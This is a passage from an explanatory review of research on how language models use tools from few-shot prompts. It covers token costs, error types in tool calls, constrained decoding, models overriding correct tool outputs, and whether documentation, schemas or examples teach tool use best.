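Each time a tool interrupts an answer, the model must restart from a prompt that now includes the tool's output. Suppose a prompt has *n* tokens, each tool output has *k*, and answering the question takes *t* calls. With Check & Fix, the model then processes roughly *t*(2*n* + *k*) tokens, because it reads one prompt to write each step and another to check it. For four steps, that is more than eight times the length of the prompt.

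Here is the average number of tokens per knowledge question for Flan-PaLM-540B with five demonstrations:

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 353 | 42 |
| Self-Ask | 1,399 | 72 |
| Inline | 1,775 | 248 |
| Search on every step | 3,221 | 72 |
| Check & Fix | 3,547 | 177 |
| RARR | 4,729 | 181 |

Jacovi and colleagues summarize the extra token use with tools as 5 to 10 times as many tokens in the prompts and 2 to 5 times as many in the answers. Their abstract describes the increase as "orders of magnitude", which is too strong. RARR, which used the most tokens, processed about 13 times as many prompt tokens as the baseline, while inline calculator calls with Flan-PaLM-540B processed only about 1.4 times as many. Token counts can also overstate the extra computation, because some software stores a processed prompt and reuses it.

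Using more tokens did not reliably produce better answers. With one search result per query, RARR beat chain of thought on MuSiQue by 1.3 points, but it processed 13 times as many input tokens and generated four times as many output tokens.

### Did the baselines have a head start?

Three of the four models had been trained on some of these question sets in the no-tool format. Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023), in *The CoT Collection*, list the nine chain-of-thought datasets used in Flan training, including GSM8K and StrategyQA. Hugging Face's *Model card for Flan-UL2* also lists GSM8K among that model's datasets. The Flan models had therefore been trained to write out a chain of thought for such problems, but they had only a few demonstrations of the tool formats.

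This practice can substantially raise few-shot scores. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 3 billion weights with and without the worked reasoning. Its few-shot average on five reasoning sets, again including GSM8K and StrategyQA, was 34.1% with the reasoning and 24.6% without it.

So the comparison with the same model without tools was not quite neutral, but the head start can't explain all the results. GPT-3 is not a Flan model, and its best method on StrategyQA also used no tool. Tools did no better on DROP, which is not one of the nine datasets. On GSM8K, which the Flan models had been trained on, two of the three scored slightly higher with a calculator.

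Long prompts probably put the tools at a further disadvantage. Google trained Flan-UL2 to handle 2,048 tokens at a time, according to Hugging Face, and tool demonstrations use these up quickly. On StrategyQA, the model's score using Self-Ask with condensed results fell from 47.2% to 17.0% and then 11.8% as the number of demonstrations rose from three to seven. Guessing yes or no would get about half of the questions right, so the model must often have given neither answer. Flan-PaLM-540B's score on DROP using Check & Fix also fell sharply, from 76.0 with three demonstrations to 45.0 with seven.

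One way to set these breakdowns aside is to compare each method's best prompt and ignore its average. Tools then win in five of the 15 usable pairings, tie in two and lose in eight. The overall picture hardly changes, but MuSiQue stands out more clearly, because tools now win there for all four models. (This comparison again favours whichever side has more versions to choose from.)

Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each setting only once and recommend that future tests use several sets of demonstrations. Their three prompt lengths are at best a partial substitute for separate sets, because the prompts draw on the same eight demonstrations. The prompt with seven must share at least two with the prompt that has three.

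### Questions that a model can answer from memory

The more serious objection is that a model can answer too many of the questions in these sets without tools. All four sets are public, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that the questions may have leaked into the training data. A model that has seen an answer doesn't need to search for it. Even without leaks, much of the material is general knowledge or simple arithmetic.

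Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this problem in *ToolQA* by writing questions about material that a model could not have memorised, such as recent flight records and made-up diaries of fictional people. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, eight demonstrations that together covered 13 tools. The demonstrations used the ReAct format, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. On easy questions, which mostly require finding one piece of information, the model's score rose from 5.6% without tools to 36.8% with them. On hard questions, which combine several pieces, it rose from 2.0% to 8.2%.

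The easy set also included 100 GSM8K problems, chosen because ChatGPT had got them wrong. On these, the model scored 23% with tools, 26% when it answered directly and 30% with chain of thought. In this experiment, tools helped the model a great deal when it had no other source for the answer, but not when it could work out the answer by reasoning.

A few demonstrations can get a model to do useful work with a tool. But a gain over a near-zero baseline is easy to achieve, as Wang and colleagues' distinction between extending and facilitating shows, and a model that fails 92% of the hard questions has not learned to use its tools well. Memory can't fully explain the 2023 results either, because Flan-PaLM-540B had plenty of room to improve on MuSiQue, where it scored 33.4 without help, and the best of 11 search methods added about two points.

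Jacovi and colleagues also left out the code interpreter, the most successful tool of the period, which Gao and colleagues had used to beat a fair baseline. The 2023 finding therefore applies to search engines and calculators and shouldn't be extended to every few-shot tool.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that their setting, if anything, favoured tools, because each task needed only one kind of tool and the model never had to choose between several. They expect more realistic tasks to be harder. This is a fair point about how hard tools are to use, but it doesn't answer the complaint about memory, because a tool can be easy to use even when the model has little need for it. Tools did help in ToolQA, where the model had 13 to choose from and almost no chance of success without them.

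All four models have long been superseded, and none had the training in tool use that current commercial models receive. In the May 2024 Google Research article whose title ends in "(yet)", Jacovi repeats that tools brought no improvement in almost all settings, which is slightly too broad a claim for MuSiQue. The article describes few-shot tool use without dedicated training as an unsolved problem. It suggests that training models to use tools "seems to be more promising", and gives Gemini, GPT-4 and Command-R as examples.

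## At which step does a tool call go wrong?

The models in the 2023 tests usually called their tools and still got many questions wrong. To see why, it helps to split a tool-assisted answer into five steps. The question about the architect of the Sydney Opera House could go wrong at any of them:

1. Deciding to call. The model answers "Finland" from memory and never searches. (The opposite failure is a call that the model doesn't need.)
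2. Choosing the tool. It sends the question to a calculator, or calls `architect_lookup`, which doesn't exist.
3. Writing the arguments. It searches for the year the Opera House opened.
4. Receiving the output. The query is sensible, but the search engine returns a page about Saarinen, or nothing.
5. Using the output. The search result names Utzon, and the model writes Saarinen anyway.

Researchers know much more about some of these steps than others. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of published failures, describes ToolScan, a list of seven kinds of error: too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, invalid formatting, and wrong argument names, types and values. None covers a model that misreads or ignores a correct result.

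### Fifty failures sorted by hand

Jacovi and colleagues looked at every step after the decision to call a tool. They drew 50 wrong answers at random from their experiments with five demonstrations and sorted them by cause. The percentages are approximate.

| Cause | Search | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input to the tool | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong output from the tool | 10% | none |
| Wrong inference from a correct result | 30% | 20% |

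They concluded that most errors came from bad calls, and that Google was rarely to blame.

Fifty cases are too few to establish much beyond that. The researchers don't say how many involved search and how many involved calculation. If the split was even, the 60% for search would be 15 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 79%, and the 80% for the calculator would be 20 answers, with an interval of about 59% to 93%. These intervals overlap so much that wrong inputs may have been equally common with both tools. The 10% for bad search results would be two or three answers. The sample also mixes several models and methods, which may have failed in different ways.

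### Two transcripts

The appendix to the same paper shows how hard it can be to say where a call went wrong. In one GSM8K problem, 240 boys make up 40% of a school, and the model has to work out the number of girls. Flan-PaLM-540B made three calls:

1. `[Calculator(240 / 40) -> 6.0]` finds 1% of the school.
2. `[Calculator(6 * 100) -> 600]` finds the whole school.
3. `[Calculator(60 / 100) * 600 -> 360]` is meant to find 60% of 600.

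The last call closes its bracket too early, so the argument is only `60 / 100`, which is 0.6, and the multiplication by 600 is outside the call. Yet the output, 360, is the right answer. The call probably failed, so the model supplied the output itself. The calculator gave the first division as 6.0, so it would probably have given this result as 360.0.

The 50 failures were all wrong answers, so they could not have included this malformed call or any other bad call that still led to a correct answer.

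In the other transcript, Flan-UL2 used Self-Ask to try to answer a question about the radio station KPRM. Its first query was for the place KPRM is licensed to broadcast to, and the answer that came back was Houston. (A station with a similar name, KPRC, is in Houston.) The next query was for the territory that contains Houston, which returned Texas, and the last was for the territory that contains Texas, which returned the United States. The model gave the United States as its final answer, but the correct answer is Hubbard County, Minnesota.

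The first query was sensible, but the answer to it was wrong, which made every later step wrong too. The model also made a separate mistake by continuing after its second query, since the question was only about which territory contains the place. Even if the first answer had been right, the extra query would have changed the model's answer from Hubbard County to Minnesota.

A single label can't capture a failed run that contains several kinds of error. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned competition maths problems into tasks with Python tools and let annotators attach several of nine error labels to each failed run. With Llama 3-8B, choosing the wrong tool was a fairly isolated mistake when the prompt listed only the right tools. When the right tools were missing, it occurred together with almost every other kind of error.

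### Calls that never happen

A model that needs several tools may call only some of them. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) found that missing calls made up 52% to 89% of the tool-selection errors in six of the models it tested, all open and with 3 to 8 billion weights. Invented tools made up 4% to 38%. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often the models failed.

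Most of the other recent counts use the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark that compares each call with the expected function and arguments. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, the best models are good at picking a function for a single request but do much worse when they must keep track of a longer exchange or decide whether to call a function.

### Choosing the tool

A little reasoning before the call can strongly affect which tool a small model picks. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested this on 200 questions from the Berkeley benchmark, each with two to four functions to choose from. Qi let the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, reason for up to a fixed number of tokens, cut it off, and then asked for the call. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all 200 questions.

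| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Invented function | Wrong function | Wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 3.0 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 1.5 |

With 32 tokens of reasoning (a sentence or two), the model almost stopped choosing the wrong function. Given a triangle with three known sides, for example, it wrote that it could use Heron's formula and then called the function with that name.

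The arguments did not improve with reasoning. Of the calls to the right function, 31% had wrong arguments without reasoning and 33% did after 32 tokens of it. The "wrong arguments" column rises mainly because more calls used the right function and could then fail on the arguments.

Longer reasoning undid the gain. On one weather question, the model picked the right function after 32 tokens of reasoning, but after 256 it called `photosynthesis.process`, which was not on the list of functions. A version of the model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern, scoring 40.5% with no reasoning, 82.5% with 32 tokens and 18.0% with 256. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini also did best with 32 tokens, but its score with 256 was still far above its score with none.

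Qi's results are not enough to conclude that models should always think briefly before a call. The two Qwen models always used their full thinking allowance, even on easy questions. Phi-3-mini often stopped early and lost much less accuracy. Qi also tested no models specially trained in long reasoning, as many current models are.

The choice also gets harder as the list of tools grows. *ToolWeaver* (2026) reports the first error in each failed run of its own system on ToolBench, a benchmark built on thousands of web services. Choosing the wrong tool was the first error in 71% of failures in the simplest group of tasks and 95% in the hardest. Wrong arguments accounted for only 5% in the hardest group, because the system rarely found the right tool and so rarely got as far as the arguments. Jacovi and colleagues gave their models one tool at a time, so their sample could hardly include errors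 in choosing a tool.

### Wrong values outlast bad syntax

The most detailed recent count of errors in single calls comes from Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They tested 18 open models on 750 questions each from the Berkeley benchmark. Four of the models did poorly, some of them mainly because software could not read their calls. The other 14 got between 84% and 91% of the calls right. Their errors break down as follows:

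| Error | Lowest rate among the 14 models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 3.2% | 9.5% |
| Wrong type, such as text for a number | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Unreadable syntax | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Invented tool or argument name | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Missing argument | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Wrong values were the most common error for 13 of the 14 models. The exception was Phi-4, which produced unreadable syntax in 7.1% of calls. Seven models made syntax errors in about 1% of calls or fewer, and 12 invented names in less than 0.5%. Size helped little with values, since the four models with 70 billion parameters still got them wrong in 4% to 6% of calls.

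The overall error rates depend heavily on the mix of questions. The best model, watt-tool-70B, made 66 errors, 35 of them on the 100 questions about Java functions and only 10 on the 400 simplest Python questions.

Other studies found similar results. *Agent Seer* (2026) examines tool calls in scenarios that a pipeline generated from tool specifications. It attributes 223 argument failures to inaccurate values, 35 to format, 31 to type and 11 to argument names. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older model GPT-4-Turbo scored 94.9 on the Seal-Tools set for tool names alone and 88.6 when the arguments also had to be right.

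Stronger models make these mistakes too. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, found that models still called wrong or invented tool names and caused errors when the tools ran. Most models succeeded less often when they made more of these errors, and the link was strongest for GPT-5. Harder tasks may cause both the errors and the lower success rates, so the errors may not explain all of the failures.

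Even a low error rate matters when a task needs many calls. If each call is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten calls in a chain will be right only about 60% of the time. Choi and colleagues found that three older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, became much less accurate as they made more calls. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro stayed far steadier, although GPT-5 rarely made long chains of calls.

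### Why better syntax can't fix a wrong value

Software can prevent malformed calls altogether. In constrained decoding, the developer supplies a schema, a formal description of what a valid call looks like. Before the model's next token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid call and sets the probability of every other token to zero. It then rescales the rest. If the model gave an allowed token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), the new probability is

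*p′*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (total probability of all allowed tokens)

Suppose the model is working on the theatre problem and has written `37` inside a calculator call. It gives `+` a probability of 50%, `*` 30%, and tokens that would break the format the other 20%. After the software removes those tokens, `+` has 62.5% and `*` has 37.5%. The call is now certain to be valid, but `+` is still more likely than `*` because rescaling never changes the order of the allowed tokens. The schema doesn't specify that rows of seats call for multiplication.

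A schema can rule out some wrong values. If a weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", the model can't write "degrees", but it can still choose the wrong unit.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, 79% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model. With it, all of them did, which eliminated the common mistake of writing a price as text instead of a number.

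The schema did not prevent other failures. One task required a web search and an email, and the smallest model wrote only the search call. Its output was still valid because the schema required at least one call, not both. Another model made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Only three of the 14 tasks involved function calls, so these results are better treated as examples than as a measurement.

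The constraint has nothing to fix when a model already writes valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time on the Berkeley benchmark, and that adding a schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

Qi constrained only the function name, by making the software pick the listed name to which the model gave the highest probability. This eliminated invented functions, but without reasoning the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose the wrong function on 24.5% of the questions. The larger Qwen model, given 32 tokens of reasoning, always chose the right function, but its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 63.5% because it wrote worse arguments after the forced name. Qi attributes this loss to how the software inserted the name into the text, so it may not apply to constrained decoding in general.

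A badly designed constraint can also block a correct response:

- If the schema lists ten tool names and nothing else, the model can no longer decline to call a tool, as *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out. The developer has to include "no tool" as an option.
- Some models mark a tool call with special tags. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that a schema meant for the final answer can make those tags impossible to write if it is active from the start.

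Since a schema can't detect a wrong value, Yeats and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell right calls from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. The probes worked much better than chance, but they raised many false alarms. For the models with 70 billion weights, a probe set to catch 90% of the wrong calls also flagged about 34% of the right ones. If one call in ten were wrong, more than three quarters of the alarms would be false.

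### When the tool itself fails

Much less is known about the fourth step, receiving the output. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) separates the model's errors from errors in the environment, which disrupt a task even if the call was correct. The two aren't always easy to distinguish. When Google returned nothing in the 2023 tests, the model made up the output and treated it as a search result in the rest of its answer. The "Houston" in the KPRM transcript could have come from either the model or the tool.

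### Overriding a correct result

A model can make a correct tool call, receive the right result and still get the answer wrong. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied this in open models trained with reinforcement learning to write and run Python while solving maths problems. They used a language model to examine more than 32,000 answers. Among the wrong answers, 40% to 60% contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output. In more than half of the conflicts, the model followed its own reasoning.

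Sometimes the model is right to override the program's result, because the program may contain a mistake. The researchers therefore also counted the wrong answers in which the model had overridden a correct result. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors in each of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets.

In one problem, the task is to find *a*², where *a* is the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The squared distance is *x*² + (*x*²/2 − 9)², which is smallest when *x*² = 16 and then equals 17. The program returned 17, but the model answered 18, the value it had reached in its own reasoning. That is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the *x*-axis.

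The 15% is a share of errors, not of all answers. A model that solves 80% of its problems and overrides a correct result in 15% of its failures does this on only 3% of the problems. The labels also come from a language model, so the figure is approximate. Still, the problem persisted even though these models had far more practice with their tool than the ones in the 2023 tests. The largest had 32 billion weights, and Python was the only tool, so the rate could be quite different for larger models or for search.

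Xu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no further training. The software takes the probability of the model's most likely token at each of the *n* positions in the program and computes the geometric mean:

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If *C* is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence instructing the model to accept the result. If *C* is lower, the sentence instructs the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. Across eight models, this method raised average accuracy on five sets of maths problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell when the researchers set the threshold so low that the models accepted every result.

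## What do examples teach about a tool, and what do they leave out?

Wrong values are the most common error in tool calls. A developer can help a model find the right values by showing it correct calls or describing the tool. Each example shows one use of the tool, while a description can cover every use.

The bakery example from earlier, `Calculator(16 * 35)`, shows the tool's name, the brackets, the asterisk for multiplication and where the call belongs in the sentence. It doesn't show whether the calculator accepts powers or percentages, or what happens if it can't parse the expression. One sentence of documentation could explain any of these points.

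Examples can also suggest rules that don't exist. If every example of a calendar search includes a start date, the examples don't show that the start date is optional.

### Two hundred renamed commands

Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, compared demonstrations with documentation for tools that the models could not have seen. They renamed 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line tools, which developers control by typing instructions. For example, `gcloud compute create NAME`, which creates a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make NAME`. The commands still worked in the same way, so the researchers could reuse Google's examples and documentation with the new names.

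The test had 50 questions, each requiring at least two commands. Documentation for all 200 commands would not fit in a prompt, so software searched it for the ten entries most relevant to each question and cut the text to at most 600 words. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 means the model's commands matched the correct ones exactly.

| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
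| Question only | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 5 demonstrations | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 10 demonstrations | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 15 demonstrations | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Documentation | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Documentation and 5 demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Documentation and 10 demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Documentation and 15 demonstrations | 0.35 | 0.42 |

In tests by Hsieh and colleagues, documentation helped far more than demonstrations, and adding demonstrations to documentation didn't help on average. A lucky choice of demonstrations may have helped a little. Next to each average, they report a higher figure that appears to be the score of the best set of demonstrations, which is 0.49 for gpt-3.5-turbo with documentation and 15 demonstrations.

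On one question, demonstrations alone were not enough for the model to set a network port correctly. It wrote `-P`, the option that sets the port in `scp`, a familiar Linux program for copying files between computers. With documentation, it wrote the correct option, `--port`. It also worked out from the documentation that it had to create a topic before sending messages to it, a step the question did not mention.

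However, the comparison partly tested coverage. Fifteen demonstrations can show only a fraction of 200 commands, whereas the software picked documentation to suit each question. A similar search for relevant demonstrations would have made the comparison fairer, but the researchers don't report one.

Demonstrations worked much better when there were fewer tools. In another test, gpt-3.5-turbo had 20 image-processing tools and had to check statements about pairs of photographs. It scored 0% with neither documentation nor demonstrations, 63.4% with documentation, 66.5% with four demonstrations and 69.1% with twelve. The documentation for these tools also contained example calls, so even the 63.4% score doesn't show what a model can do without examples.

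### Which examples, how many and in what order

With two demonstrations, the average score on the photograph test was 43.1%. The standard deviation across random choices of demonstrations was 16.1 percentage points, compared with 0.1 when there were twelve demonstrations. Two developers who each wrote a couple of sensible examples could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

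Most research on this problem concerns few-shot prompting in general, not tool use. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that whether one example works better than none depends heavily on which example it is, and that advice on how many examples to use doesn't always carry over to a different set or order of examples.

The evidence on whether the order of examples matters is mixed. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the same examples shifted accuracy by tens of percentage points. But in *D.Va* (2025), a small Llama model scored 68.7, 68.9 and 69.3 with three orderings of a carefully chosen set. To separate the effect of order from the effect of which examples are chosen, *Order Matters* (2025) proposes shuffling a fixed set, then changing the set while sorting each new set by the same rule.

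*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) describes more systematic ways to choose examples. Some methods pick examples similar to the new question, while others aim for a varied set. Varied examples seem to suit a tool with many options, since ten similar calls may reveal little more than a single call would.

### Learning a tool from examples alone

In *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025) studied the case where a tool has no usable documentation. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of functions that one program offers to others. For each function, the researchers collected demonstrations that showed a user's request, the steps so far and the next call. In one demonstration, the next call replies to an email after a search has found the email's ID.

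The table compares five demonstrations per function with the original documentation. Each cell gives the success rate with demonstrations first, in per cent.

| Test | o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 41.5 / 24.2 | 50.7 / 17.2 | 17.8 / 17.3 |
| τ-Bench (online shop) | 48.5 / 78.6 | 42.1 / 69.1 | 54.6 / 86.3 |
| CRMArena (customer records) | 69.2 / 72.1 | 12.0 / 29.3 | 66.3 / 84.5 |

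Models did better with demonstrations on WorkBench, though only barely in GPT-4o's case, and better with documentation on the other two tests. Patel and colleagues warn that the test requests resembled the demonstrated ones, since many involved the same few jobs, such as sending an email or cancelling an order. A model could often copy a call and change the details, which would make demonstrations look more useful than they would be for unfamiliar requests.

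Larger sets of demonstrations rarely helped. On WorkBench, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 50.7% with five demonstrations per function to 34.2% with 15, and recovered only to 40.1% with 35. On the other two tests, most of the larger sets exceeded the models' input limits, so the resulting scores of zero don't measure learning.

Patel and colleagues also had a model write documentation from the demonstrations, and its mistakes show what is hard to infer from examples. Some WorkBench functions take optional start and end times. The more demonstrations the model saw, the more often it described these times as required. They suspect that the model mistook frequent use for a requirement. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 32.4% of the tasks with documentation generated from five demonstrations per function, but on only 15.5% with documentation generated from 35.

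The generated documentation also never mentioned that order numbers in τ-Bench must begin with "#". If a call left the symbol out, the shop's software returned only "Order not found". With this documentation, o3-mini succeeded on 9% of the tasks, compared with 41% when the researchers attached the original example calls, presumably because the calls showed the symbol. Adding an explicit warning about the symbol to a similar version of the documentation raised o3-mini's success rate from 10% to 49%. The examples and the warning conveyed the rule about equally well, but o3-mini still did much better with the original documentation, succeeding on 78% of the tasks.

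### Conventions that a schema leaves open

A schema fixes the names and types of a tool's arguments but often leaves their conventions open. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) illustrates this with a tool that creates support tickets. Only the title is required, and the schema doesn't settle several other questions:

- The due date is a piece of text. Should the model write "2024-11-06", "Nov 6, 2024" or a date with a time?
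- The ID of the person reporting the problem is also text. Is it "12345", "USR-12345" or a long random identifier?
- Contact details are optional. When should the model include them?
- A ticket can have an escalation level and a deadline in hours. How do these depend on its priority?

Anthropic's solution is to attach sample inputs to the tool's definition. The three samples for this tool, slightly shortened, are:

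| Title | Priority | Reporter | Due date | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login page returns 500 error | critical | USR-12345, with email and phone | 2024-11-06 | level 2, notify manager, 4 hours |
| Add dark mode support | none given | USR-67890, no contact details | none given | none given |
| Update API documentation | none given | none given | none given | none given |

The first sample shows the date format, and the first two show the style of the IDs. The third has only a title, which shows that the other fields are optional. A similarly minimal example might have prevented the mistake about optional times in WorkBench.

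The samples are still consistent with several escalation rules. The four-hour deadline might apply to every critical ticket or only to login failures. No sample shows a medium-priority bug. A written description could state the policy.

In Anthropic's internal tests, examples raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. The company doesn't describe the tests or report a comparison with a description that states the same conventions. A sentence such as "Write dates as YYYY-MM-DD" might have produced some of the same gain.

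Anthropic still tells developers, "Clear descriptions are most important." It recommends examples for tools with nested or format-sensitive inputs, suggests one to five per tool, and expects little benefit when a tool has a single parameter with an obvious use. The search engine and calculator in the 2023 tests were close to that last case, since each took one short piece of text. There were few conventions for examples to teach, so adding more would probably not have fixed the wrong queries and sums.

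*MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) also reports a small experiment on teaching format with one example. The model connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and starts with no tool descriptions. When it needs a tool, it writes a short request that names the kind of service and the operation, and software looks for the closest match among as many as 2,797 tools. Adding one example of a request improved accuracy only "marginally".

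Fei and colleagues suggest that the example showed the model what the two parts of a tool request mean and how to phrase them. Without it, the model might have written "read the file" instead of `filesystem_read`, which is closer to the wording of real tool descriptions. The example did not teach the model how to use the tools it requested.

### Examples of the right function

Examples seem to help much more when they show the exact function that a task requires. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,670 programming tasks that involved new or recently changed functions from 20 Python libraries. The models wrote library calls inside a program rather than calling tools as agents, but learning an unfamiliar function is a similar problem in both settings.

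The researchers kept only tasks that the model had failed three times out of three without help. They then supplied different kinds of information about the function. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, their main model, solved the following shares of the tasks:

| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function behaves | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code of the function | 50.0% |
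| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Examples alone did almost as well as everything together, and they beat the name and parameters on all six models tested. The 3.2% is not a fair measure of tool descriptions, because a normal description includes the function's name and arguments, which the researchers supplied separately here.

Adding a formal list of parameters to the examples helped more when an existing function had changed than when the function was new. The score rose from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. An example may not show which requirement has changed, and the model may still follow the old version. In the `-P` error, the model similarly filled a gap in the examples with something familiar.

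These results don't really contradict those of Hsieh and colleagues. In NovelAPIBench, every example showed the function that the model needed. When software had to search for the information among many functions, the model's score with every kind of information fell from 71.4% to 51.0%, although examples were still the most useful kind. A developer with five tools can write good examples for each one, but with hundreds of tools, the difficulty is finding the right examples for each request.

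### Examples made by trying the tool

A program can produce examples by experimenting with the tool. In the method of Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, a model works backwards from a successful call:

1. It reads the existing documentation and tries calls until some succeed, using the error messages to correct itself.
2. For each successful call, it writes a question that the call would answer, along with the answer.
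3. The system scores the examples. It prefers clear ones that the model they are meant to help gets wrong.
4. The first model then rewrites the documentation. The system keeps the version that gives the best results on the new examples.

Starting from a successful call ensures that the example's arguments are valid. A model that wrote the question first might never find a call that answers it.

The table shows average percentage scores, first on part of the Berkeley benchmark and then on StableToolBench, where most requests need several functions.

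| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 85.9 / 55.8 | 90.8 / 63.1 | 87.0 / 60.7 |
| Rewritten documentation | 89.9 / 57.9 | 93.6 / 64.4 | 89.0 / 63.5 |
| Original documentation and examples | 90.8 / 59.5 | 92.7 / 67.8 | 91.9 / 65.3 |
| Rewritten documentation and examples | 92.9 / 62.2 | 94.5 / 69.2 | 92.5 / 65.9 |

Fang and colleagues found that examples helped more than rewriting the documentation in five of six comparisons, and that doing both worked best in all six. Hsieh and colleagues had found no benefit from adding demonstrations to documentation. The results probably differ because Fang and colleagues produced examples for each tool separately and favoured examples that were difficult for the model. The two Llama models scored 1.0 to 1.5 points lower on StableToolBench when difficult examples were not favoured.

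Trying a tool can also expose errors in its documentation. In one case, the documentation listed two required parameters, `start_date` and `end_date`, but they were named `from` and `to`, and both were optional. The system eventually inferred this from failed calls.

The method works poorly with tools that need a long ID or a security token, because a model can't guess these and may have to get them from another tool first. Experimenting is also risky with tools that send messages or spend money.

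### How many examples is a description worth?

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) quantify the trade-off in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* Their tasks involve predicting numbers, not using tools, so the figures don't apply directly to tool use. In their mathematical model, a task is a formula with *d* unknown coefficients. A demonstration gives an input and a slightly noisy output, while a description gives an estimate of every coefficient with precision *c*. A higher *c* means the estimate is closer to the truth.

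If a description together with *n* demonstrations gives the same expected error as *n*\* demonstrations alone, the description is worth *n*\* − *n* demonstrations.

Before any demonstrations, a reliable description leaves an expected error of *d*/*c*. With *t* demonstrations and no description, the error is *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1), assuming that the predictor knows almost nothing in advance. The two errors are equal when

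*t* = *c* + *d* + 1

With *d* = 5 and *c* = 100, the description is therefore worth about 106 demonstrations.

The description is worth much less if it could be wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it refers to a different task. Without demonstrations, even an ideal predictor can't determine whether the description is correct, and it is worth fewer than five demonstrations. Making it more precise hardly helps. After 100 demonstrations, however, the description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations, because the predictor can check it against the ones it has seen. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction that may be wrong should come with demonstrations.

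They also tested six language models on a simpler task, estimating an average. All six ran with reasoning before the answer, and five also ran without it. Without reasoning, all five gained less than a third of what an ideal predictor would gain from a very precise description. With reasoning, four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as well as the ideal predictor. So a model may need to reason before it can make good use of a precise description.

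*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that most servers offering tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had at least one kind of flaw in their descriptions. About 73% had repeated tool names. Repeated names are confusing but not necessarily false, so this figure doesn't measure how often descriptions are wrong. The paper also found that description quality affected which tool a model chose.

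### What each format supplies

A tool's definition can combine a schema, a written description and examples, and each is best at supplying different information.

| What the model needs to know | Schema | Written description | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and types of arguments | All of them | If the author lists them | Only those in the examples |
| Which arguments are optional | Yes | If stated | Only if some examples omit them |
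| Formats of dates and IDs | Only if it specifies a pattern | If stated | Yes |
| Which arguments belong together | Rarely | If stated | Suggested, but open to several readings |
| When to call the tool | No | If stated | Only if they include the user's request |
| Which call must come first | No | If stated | Only if they show earlier steps |
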